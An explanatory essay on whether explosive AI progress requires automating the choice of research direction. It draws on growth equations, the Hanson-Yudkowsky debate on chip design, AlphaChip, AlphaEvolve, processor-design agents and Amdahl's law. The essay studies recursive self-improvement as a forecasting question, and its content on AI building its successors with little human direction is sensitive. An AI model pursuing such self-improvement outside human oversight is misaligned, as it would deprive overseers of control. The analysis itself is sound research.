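# Does explosive AI progress require automating the choice of what to research next?

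## The AI research chain and the claim about automating it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI systems so effectively that years of progress happen in months. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, and it remained a thought experiment for decades. It has become a practical matter because AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building new ones. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark.

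The AI research chain runs from choosing a question through designing, coding, running and interpreting experiments to deciding what to do next. Chip designers and chip factories supply the hardware. A common argument in AI forecasting is that if AI takes over some steps, such as coding or chip design, while people remain necessary for the others, it will bring steady gains like those that better tools have long brought. According to this argument, explosive progress requires AI to take over research direction as well, which means deciding which questions to pursue, which experiments get computing power (compute) and when to drop a line of work.

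Anthropic's essay presents a version of each half of the claim as a scenario. In one, AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the other, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends largely on the supply of compute. "Steady" progress can therefore still be large. The difference between the two halves is whether progress keeps speeding up by itself.

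### One improvement on its way round the chain

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn to solve long problems faster if its training rewarded useful intermediate steps as well as correct final answers. Before this idea improves anything, it must go through six phases of work: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The phases come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks that the research institute Epoch AI modeled on O\*NET, the US database of occupations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same phases to classify the output of the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with some independence.

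Someone first has to judge that the idea deserves a researcher's time and a share of the compute ahead of the other ideas in the queue. At OpenAI, people set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote between January and August 2026. This is weak evidence on its own, since a decision takes fewer words than a program, but it agrees with the company's account of who decides.

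The next phase is designing the test, which includes deciding which model to train, how to score an intermediate step, and what to compare the result with. People and AI systems share this work. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

Building the test means writing the reward code, the dataset and the evaluation. At Anthropic, AI systems now write most of the code, and engineers direct and review the work. Once the training run starts, somebody has to watch for problems and keep the chips working, and agents now do much of that too. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the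 one debugging setting responsible. Anthropic says this kind of debugging usually takes two to three days.

Then somebody has to interpret the results. If the model's score rises by two points, the new reward may have worked, or the model may have learned to collect credit for steps that only look useful. Anthropic says people are still better than AI at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. After that, the team communicates the finding. This phase could shrink as AI takes over more of the chain, since Epoch AI suggests that AI systems may not need to write summary memos if they can communicate with each other in other ways.

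The hunch then goes back to the decision-makers, who choose whether to use the method in the main training run of the company's next flagship model. If they do and the method works at full scale, the next model is a little better, researchers adopt it as their coding agent, and it helps produce the next improvement. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can delay the whole loop.

The generation time, which is how long one improvement takes to go round the loop, depends on what has improved. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months and that fine-tuning is much quicker. Better chip technology takes many months, because factories have to adopt it and then produce a stock of new chips. Building new chip factories takes years.

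How much of the chain AI already runs depends on what you count. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, explains "leads" in nearly the same terms as level 4. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both companies are well into partial automation but some way short of full automation.

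### Good's argument and the meanings of RSI

Good assumed a far more capable machine than any of these. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities". In the passage that Forethought reproduces, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

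Choosing what to build next is an intellectual activity, so Good's premise already includes research direction. His conclusion concerns what would follow from full automation, and he doesn't argue that a machine with narrower skills would fail to cause an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also dispute his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They object that it need not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, or if some scarce input limits the feedback loop.

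People use the modern name for the loop, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in different senses, which makes the disagreement harder to see. Anthropic's essay reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the term more loosely. In *An Alien Mind*, he associates RSI with machine intelligence taking a growing role in its own development, and he wants people to remain part of that loop. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of RSI has gone on for years, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Cunningham and colleagues remark that, on the broadest usage, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify.

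These choices of wording can settle the question before anyone looks at evidence. RSI does not require automated research direction if it means any contribution by AI to better AI, because that is already happening, but it does by definition if it means full autonomy. Neither definition helps a forecaster predict whether progress will speed up.

For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the term aside and define three things separately. *R&D automatability* means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might have such AI and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI is enough to keep progress speeding up even if no outside input grows, including the human workforce and the stock of chips. An *intelligence explosion*, in their strict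 sense, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an explosion less strictly, as advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. This definition is more useful for forecasting, since physical limits rule out infinite progress. They regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software improvements alone, but it is not sufficient, because progress could speed up slightly for a while and then reach a ceiling.

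### The growth equation

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Economists study this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for innovation in general, and both Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues apply a version of it to AI:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues take it to be algorithmic efficiency, so A is higher when a developer needs less compute to train a model to a given capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to match the training performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, so A rose 700-fold by that measure. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate of progress, or the amount that research adds to A per unit of time. E is research effort by people or AI, and c is a constant that fixes the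 units.

The argument depends on two parameters, λ (lambda) and β (beta). λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0 and effort stays the same, a 1% higher A raises the rate of progress by 1%. If β is 0.5, it raises the rate by only about 0.5%.

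People usually describe AI progress in doublings. For doublings to arrive at regular intervals, the amount that research adds each month has to rise in proportion to the level of technology, A. If a 1% increase in A raises that monthly amount by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it raises the amount by less than 1%, each doubling takes longer than the one before and growth fades. If it raises the amount by more than 1%, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

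Better AI technology can raise the rate of progress in two ways. Discoveries can build on earlier ones, which is the A term in the equation. Better technology can also increase E, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add the two effects together. The table shows the combined effect for λ = 1 and β = 0.5, with a first doubling that takes 12 months. These values of λ and β make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

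| Extra research effort from a 1% better technology | Extra progress in total | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None (a fixed human staff) | 0.5% | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1% (AI does all the research) | 1.5% | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

With a fixed human staff, growth fades. This fits the record in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues report that in these industries the direct effect of better technology is well below 1%, and steady growth has required ever more research effort.

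When AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to A, at least in the simple case that Chan and colleagues model. The loop then accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. They express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the table r is 2, and each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months, hence the phrase "infinity in finite time." Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has broken down, because hardware can operate only so fast and researchers must solve some problems one after another.

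The case in between bears most directly on the claim about research direction. Growth in the equation depends on how strongly research effort responds to better technology, not on whether AI performs every step. In this example, half of the full response is enough to keep growth steady, and anything above half accelerates it. A partly automated chain could therefore, in principle, produce accelerating growth.

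Cunningham and colleagues warn, however, that the response may weaken if AI can help with only some parts of research, for example because it lacks taste. Taste is skill at choosing research directions, and it shows in how much progress a given number of experiments yields. Human labour would then be the scarce input, and adding more AI labour would help less and less, so a loop that had been accelerating could stall.

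### Necessary, sufficient, or a matter of speed

If explosive progress requires automating research direction, then no chain in which people still choose the direction can stay above the threshold long enough to fit years of progress into months. One counterexample would refute this claim. Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an explosion could start well before full automation, because AI would probably already be giving researchers a substantial boost. Anthropic argues that acceleration would still compound even if Claude never acquires good research taste, since each person could spend most of their time on direction and steer far more work. The same essay reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, so Anthropic's argument depends on how much the remaining human steps slow the rest of the work.

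Good's claim is that automating the whole chain is *sufficient* for an explosion. In the equation, this claim fails if β exceeds λ. Chan and colleagues list four frictions in all: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Full automation removes only the third. Someone could therefore accept that an explosion requires automated research direction and still doubt that automating it would lead to one.

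However those two disputes are resolved, the order in which AI takes over the steps can affect *takeoff speed*, the pace at which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If AI took over coding and running experiments five years before it could choose directions, faster engineering would raise A throughout those five years. By the time AI could set directions, AI progress would already be faster, and some of the easier discoveries would have been made. If AI learned to do both in the same year, the change from a human pace to a machine pace would be much more abrupt. Generation time limits the speed in either case. An AI system might invent a better way to train models in an afternoon, but if the method only works when a developer trains a new model from scratch, it adds nothing to the research workforce until that training run ends.

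## Chip design: better tools compared with automated researchers

Chip design is the oldest working example of computers helping to make better computers. By 2008, engineers had used computers to design chips for decades, and computing power had doubled roughly every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. That December, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in his post *Sustained Strong Recursion* whether using computers to design chips explained this trend. The post was part of an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

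### One bond or reinvested interest

Yudkowsky starts with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. When somebody tells him to invest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500 too. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, so his total earnings after t years are $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, a slightly steeper straight line.

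Now suppose he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the interest. The holding grows exponentially, by 4% a year, because the reinvested interest also earns interest. After 20 years it is worth about $220,000.

To tell these cases apart, Yudkowsky imagines $10,000 falling out of the sky. If the friend always invests half of any money he gets, the windfall raises his income in every later year. If he buys a fixed $100 of bonds each year, the windfall makes no lasting difference. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) that optimizes its own code is like the purchase of a single bond, because it gets faster once and another pass adds nothing further.

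Yudkowsky then applied the windfall test to Intel. He imagined its engineers using only computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they gained the speed but learned nothing about how the machines worked. He guessed that "not all that much happens" in either case, and that the 18-month doubling time might become 17 or 19 months. As far as he knew, computing power did not limit the engineers' progress, and Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on its own computers. He added that he did not work at Intel and was ready to be corrected.

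Ten years of Moore's law multiply computing power by about 100. If this guess is right, and a hundredfold change in the engineers' computers shifts the 18-month doubling time by only one month, then computers that are 1% better speed up chip progress by about 0.01%. In the previous section's worked example, research effort had to rise by 0.5% for every 1% improvement in technology to keep growth steady.

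### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky writes that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers." He imagines that the engineers and everyone else in the economy are software running on the chips the engineers design, and that robots get faster at the same rate. If these engineers received chips from six doublings in the future, they and the factories would work 64 times as fast.

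Let s be the speed of computers and y the total working time the engineers have experienced. Human engineers experience time at the same rate as the calendar, so y equals calendar time t. In suitable units, Moore's law is then s = e^t.

This record fits two explanations equally well: chips could improve with calendar time or with the time that engineers spend working on them. The two have always been the same. Yudkowsky thinks the second explanation is far more plausible, since the calendar does not design chips, and so he writes s = e^y. Engineers who run on their own chips get through s years of work in each calendar year, which gives

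dy/dt = s = e^y

Dividing by e^y and integrating gives y = −ln(C − t), where C depends on the starting point, and the speed of computers is s = 1/(C − t). The speed goes to infinity as t approaches C. If the doubling time is 18 months at the start, this happens after about 26 months.

Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a simpler version, in which the engineers move to new chips only when a full doubling is complete.

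| Doubling | Speed of the engineers | Months it takes | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 2× | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 4× | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 8× | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| 5 | 16× | 1.125 | 34.875 |

Each row takes half as long as the one above, so the total approaches 18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 36 months. The smooth version arrives ten months earlier because its engineers benefit from every small improvement immediately.

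Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity and called the whole scenario unrealistic. He also considered what would happen if Moore's law stalled from 2020 to 2030. The engineers running as software would also experience ten years without progress, but if they had started in 2008, they would by then be running 256 times as fast, so the ten years would take about two weeks by the calendar. If hands and instruments limited the work instead of thought, he would use their speed in the equation in place of the speed of computers. That exception matters a great deal for chips because they have to be manufactured.

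### Objections from an economist and an engineer

Hanson objected to the word "recursion". If it means accelerating growth, Yudkowsky still has to show that sped-up researchers would produce it. If it means a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, many such loops never accelerate. Hanson also complained that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

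Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither. "Adding a recursion" turns a process that depends on time, y = F(t), into one that depends on its own output, dy/dt = F(y). The new process does not have to explode. It is slower than the old one if returns are weak enough, and it can get stuck for a billion years if F goes flat. So the useful comparison is between two versions of the same system, such as Intel with old computers and Intel with new ones. Hanson replied that he still did not know where a "fractional" effect ended and a "tremendous" one began.

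In the growth equation, a loop accelerates when a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by more than 1/r percent, where r is the returns to research. That threshold was 0.5% in the earlier example, where r was 2, and it would be 0.25% if r were 4. The same tool could therefore produce steady gains in one field and accelerating gains in another.

Hanson complained more generally that Yudkowsky relied on quantities nobody had measured. Unlike the number of transistors on a chip, "knowledge" and "difficulty" have no agreed units. Yudkowsky's 2013 report imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people, completing a year of thought in about 31 seconds. He finds it absurd that they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. He also argues that if the difficulty of improving chips were rising fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers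 could not have kept Moore's law going.

This last argument is incomplete because the number of people working on chips did not stay constant, as one commenter on the original post pointed out. Cunningham and colleagues found that the industry needed ever more research effort. Moore's law could have continued even as each doubling became harder, so we can't infer from it how fast progress would be with a fixed number of engineers. The equation dy/dt = e^y leaves out any rise in difficulty.

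Other commenters disputed the guess about Intel. One said that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Someone replied that they could use a cluster of old machines, at a cost that would still be small for a company of Intel's size. The most informative answer came from Jed, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, the department that works out how to manufacture chips. He said that more computing power did speed up progress, probably close to linearly, and that "the multiplier is not small".

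Jed explained that the slowest paths through a chip limit its speed, and that engineers find these paths with physical simulations. Better simulations let them design closer to the limit. Clusters were hard to use for this because few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once. When asked for numbers, Jed guessed that a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future.

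But Jed did not extend this guess to manufacturing. Better processes require physical experiments, and he cautiously assumed that extra computing power would not speed these up at all. On this assumption, Intel would have tried far more radical designs. But the manufacturing process also limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so the transistor count, which Moore's law is strictly about, might have grown no faster. Jed's comment is a heavily hedged, informal estimate by one former employee, but he knew the work. His account suggests that Yudkowsky was wrong about how much computing power helps design but may have been roughly right about the overall trend. In a footnote to his later report, Yudkowsky concedes that engineers can no longer design a chip with more than two billion transistors without computer assistance.

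Tim Tyler, whose view the post set out to refute, thought the test was too narrow. He accepted that Intel's chips have only a small direct effect on Intel's own productivity, but argued that they also help the people who write Intel's software tools and the companies that make its other equipment. Replacing only the computers on the engineers' desks leaves out this indirect feedback. His point suggests that 0.01% is too low as an estimate for the whole economy, though he offered no number of his own.

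Earlier in the debate, Hanson had cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 that a team could build computer tools and use them to build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and the tools never seem to have made the team dramatically better at improving them. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the tools had simply not sped up Engelbart's engineering enough for the improvements to compound quickly.

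### What the argument leaves open about research direction

Yudkowsky's argument is about who does the research, and it does not single out the choice of direction. In his scenario everybody runs on the chips, including the engineers who choose the next architecture, those who check it for bugs and the managers who pay for both. Because they all speed up together, we cannot tell from the scenario which of them matters most. The equation would no longer hold as written if the people who choose the architecture stayed human, but it would also fail if only the people who check for bugs did.

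He did think faster minds were worth more than extra ones, because he believed ten thousand researchers could not do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years. He thought better-designed minds were worth even more, since no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. Good judgement about what to work on might be part of what makes a mind better, but he did not make that argument here.

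We can apply the windfall test to real systems by asking who chose each system's objective and whether better chips or better AI would lead the system to produce further gains. Google's use of AI in chip design is a good first case because the company trains its AI on the resulting chips.

### AlphaChip and the dispute about baselines

AlphaChip is a Google system for floorplanning, the stage at which engineers decide where each block of circuitry goes on a chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game. The system places components one at a time on an empty grid, receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout, and learns which placements lead to high rewards. Before working on a new chip, it is trained on blocks from earlier generations. Google DeepMind says AlphaChip takes hours to produce layouts that would take people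 weeks or months, and that they are as good as human ones or better.

Google has used these layouts in several generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the chip it uses to train and run its AI models. Google claimed in a 2021 *Nature* paper that the method saved thousands of hours of human work per TPU generation, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. The company made the code public in 2022.

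Critics dispute whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. Markov (2023), who has worked on the physical design of chips for more than 20 years, concluded from two independent evaluations that the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old algorithm that makes random changes to a layout and becomes less likely to keep harmful ones as it runs. Markov also wrote that most of the inputs needed to reproduce the *Nature* paper's results had been withheld.

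Google's researchers objected in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Markov's critique relied on two papers that had not been peer reviewed, and that one of them, by Cheng and colleagues, had not followed standard machine-learning practices. AlphaChip is supposed to improve with training, so an evaluation could underrate it if it was poorly trained. The paper also says that in each of the three later generations of Google's TPU chips, AlphaChip had designed a larger share of the blocks and beaten human experts by a wider margin.

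Outsiders cannot check that claim. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google and DeepMind for results on public benchmarks and did not get them. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that nobody could call the claims wrong, but that researchers had not been able to verify them. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for commercial chips, but much weaker evidence that rival software would have done worse, because Google has not published the comparison that would settle this.

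Even if Google's claims about AlphaChip are entirely right, people chose its objective. They decided what the new TPU should do, divided it into blocks and defined what counts as a good layout. The gains seem to repeat to some extent, since AlphaChip learns from earlier designs and Google gives it more blocks each time. But much faster chips would add little. If AlphaChip ran on hardware 100 times as fast, a layout that now takes hours would take minutes, but the rest of the design process would take as long as before.

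### AlphaEvolve's changes to chips, kernels and scheduling

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It is more general than AlphaChip because it can work on anything that a programmer can express as code and score automatically. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones.

Google reported several results from using AlphaEvolve in its own operations. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up two kernels, which are small programs that perform basic operations on a chip. One kernel, which multiplies large matrices for Gemini, became 23% faster, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The other, which a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one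 another, became up to 32.5% faster. For an upcoming TPU, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers adopted the change after checking that the circuit still worked correctly.

People chose these problems and how to score the answers. But AlphaEvolve chose what to try next within each problem, so it set a small part of the research direction.

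The saving in training time creates a feedback loop, because Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, but the loop is weak. Cutting a three-month training run by 1% saves about a day. For the gains to compound, that day would have to help the next version of AlphaEvolve find further savings, and those savings would have to keep coming as the obvious inefficiencies disappeared. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that the feedback takes months.

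### Agents that design whole processors

AlphaChip handles one stage of chip design. Agents based on language models have since taken on nearly the whole process, though for small processors. *QiMeng* (2025), a project that aims to fully automate processor design, puts the number of possible designs for a 32-bit processor at 10 to the power of 10^540. No computer can try them all, so a designer, whether human or AI, has to know which options are worth considering.

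In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), an agent wrote a blueprint for a processor, turned it into code that describes the circuits, and tested and corrected that code. It worked on several simple processors of increasing complexity. People helped with debugging, and the study recommends that a human architect stay involved.

Three months later, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that its agent had gone from a 219-word brief to a complete processor layout in 12 hours without help. The agent first proposed a design and reviewed it. It then wrote the circuit code for each module along with tests, and compared the processor's behaviour with a standard simulator. When a test failed, the agent traced the fault. In one case it found that after a jump in the program, the processor was still executing instructions that it should have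 skipped. Once the design worked, the agent reorganized the circuits to make them faster.

The finished processor ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, below the 1.6 GHz in the brief. On a common benchmark it scored about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. Krishna and colleagues contrast the project with the 18 to 36 months and more than $400 million that a leading-edge chip usually requires. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, since a leading-edge chip is vastly more complicated. Checking such a chip for bugs often accounts for more than half of the total cost, because a single manufacturing attempt can cost tens of millions of dollars.

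The 219 words contain most of the important choices. People decided that the processor should have a simple five-stage pipeline and handle one instruction at a time, and they chose the benchmark for the agent to maximize. The agent made real design decisions within those limits. It built several versions of the pipeline in full to compare them, and it came up with a fast multiplier that nobody had asked for.

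People and agents divided the work similarly in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), although the processor was more ambitious. A person set the goals at each stage, suggested directions such as executing instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, coding, analysis and checking. In some runs, a more capable model directed a cheaper one, specifying a hypothesis, the criteria for success and how much computing power to use for each task.

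That last detail suggests that choosing a research direction can be partly automated. Here an AI system allocated compute among small experiments while a person set the course of the project. Automation of these choices may well proceed this way, with people making fewer and broader ones over time.

Whether the gains from these agents repeat depends on the source of the improvement. The small processors do not run the language models that designed them, so improving the processors does not directly improve the agents. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on designing hardware and software together, cites a follow-up to Design Conductor in which an agent built an inference accelerator, a chip that runs AI models, in 80 hours. If a company manufactured such a chip and ran its design agents on it, improvements to the chip would directly benefit the agents.

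Design agents also benefit much more from Yudkowsky's windfall than AlphaChip does. Both the language model and the simulation software run on computers. If everything in Design Conductor's 12-hour job ran 100 times as fast, the job would take about seven minutes, though manufacturing the chip would not speed up in the same way. A better language model would help too, and AI developers release new ones every few months. At the design stage of a simple processor, then, software already does the engineers' work, although people still write the brief.

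### How a fully automated chip loop could accelerate

So far AI has taken over parts of chip design, and the gains look steady. Forethought asks what would happen if AI did all of the intellectual work in the chip industry, including choosing what to research. The group distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms and data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

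Forethought estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI has fully automated the work. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Feedback loop | Chance of sustaining acceleration by itself | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | Training new models: months |
| Chip technology | about 65% | Changing factories and making new chips: many months |
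| Chip production | about 80% | Building new factories: years |

It puts the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops.

The 65% figure starts from the history of chips, according to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). In recent decades, each doubling of the total inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, so r was about 5. AI would replace only the intellectual work. If that work makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls to about 3.

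The estimate of r then rises to about 6, because better chips let a company train more capable AI researchers as well as run more of them. It falls again to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and falls further because some experts think current chip technology is close to its limits. Forethought concludes that r is still comfortably above 1, the level needed for acceleration.

These numbers come from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and the 60% is an assumption. The historical figure of 5 covers all the inputs to hardware research, so it does not show what would happen if only the intellectual work increased. With a thousand times as much thinking but the same laboratory equipment, progress might fall well short of what that figure implies.

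If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens the claim that automating chip work can bring only steady gains. With r at 3, the loop accelerates once a 1% improvement in chips raises research effort by more than about 0.33%. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implies an increase of only about 0.01%, but a chip industry that relied heavily on AI engineers could pass the 0.33% threshold before AI did all the work.

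Forethought notes that more computing power improves AI even if the software stays the same. AI that directed chip research could therefore drive acceleration while people still directed research on AI software. Forethought nevertheless expects AI to automate software research first, because chip research involves more varied tasks and physical experiments, and experts pass much of the knowledge to apprentices without writing it down.

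Manufacturing would slow the start of such a loop. A factory can begin making a new design within weeks if its existing equipment can handle it, but replacing the world's stock of chips takes much longer. Forethought estimates from the growth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue that factories need about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. A developer could collect enough new chips for one large training run sooner by taking a bigger share of the output. Improvements to the manufacturing process take longer, since companies such as ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, must build new equipment and factories must install it.

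In Yudkowsky's series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months, a 12-month delay would already hold up the second doubling, which is meant to take 9 months. Forethought expects AI to shorten these delays over time. In its gradual scenario, advances in software and chip technology are not enough and AI must also automate chip production. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

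## How one unautomated step limits the whole chain

Forethought's estimates for chips assume that AI does all the intellectual work. If people still do one step, the time that step takes limits the speed of the whole chain, however fast the other steps become.

### Thirty days of execution and three days of choice

Suppose a research team takes 33 days to complete one research cycle. Designing, coding, running and analyzing an experiment takes 30 days, and people then spend three days deciding what to do next. If AI cuts the 30 days to one, the cycle takes four days and the team works 8.25 times as fast. Even if those steps took no time, the cycle would still take three days, so automating them can never make the team more than 11 times as fast.

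| Days of execution | Days of human choice | Speed of the team | Share of the cycle spent on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 1× | 9% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.5× | 23% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.5× | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 8.25× | 75% |
| 0 | 3 | 11× | 100% |

Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors that work in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that computers then executed were data-management housekeeping, which seemed to need doing one step at a time. He thought designers might halve this share but almost certainly could not cut it by two-thirds. Parallel processing could then make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

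His paper contains no equations, but the usual modern form is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that goes on the improved part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the example, p is 30/33 and s is 30.

As execution gets faster, the time humans spend choosing experiments matters more. At the outset, halving that time would make the team only 5% faster. Once execution takes a day, the same saving would make it 60% faster. The team then has a strong reason to let AI choose, even if AI chooses badly. With enough compute, an AI system that chose instantly would let the team run four times as many experiments, so the team would learn more overall even if it learned only a third as much from each one.

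Real teams can plan one experiment while others are running. With enough staff and compute, someone who needs three days for each choice could keep 11 experiments going at once and finish 11 times as many, even if each one still took 30 days. But the limit is still one new experiment every three days, because this person can't choose them any faster.

The team could get around the limit by doing more with each choice. Justin Rattner of Intel noted in a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that the sequential part becomes negligible on larger problems, which makes large numbers of processors very efficient. Similarly, agents could run a hundred variations of an experiment where people used to run one. The team could also spend less effort on choosing and test all ten of its candidate ideas. How far this works depends on how well running more experiments can make up for limited judgement about which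 ones to run.

### Complementary tasks and the Baumol effect

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest task limits the pace of the whole chain. If σ is between 0 and 1, the tasks are called complements, and extra work on one can make up for part of the shortage, up to a limit. If σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and enough of the plentiful one can make the scarce one unnecessary.

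Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a reason to treat research tasks as complements. The standard growth equation adds all research effort together, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implication implausible.

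When tasks are complements, the slowest-improving ones become more important over time. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, people buy only somewhat more of them, and a growing share of spending goes to things that are still expensive, including many services. The slow industries increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows, which is known as the Baumol effect. The same effect appears in the table above, where choice grows from 9% of the cycle to 75% although nobody has become slower at choosing.

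*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, combines the Baumol effect with automation. People or machines do each of many tasks, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1). Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one simulation of the wider economy, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until people have almost nothing left to do. People still earn about two-thirds of all income, because their few tasks are essential and the machines' output is cheap.

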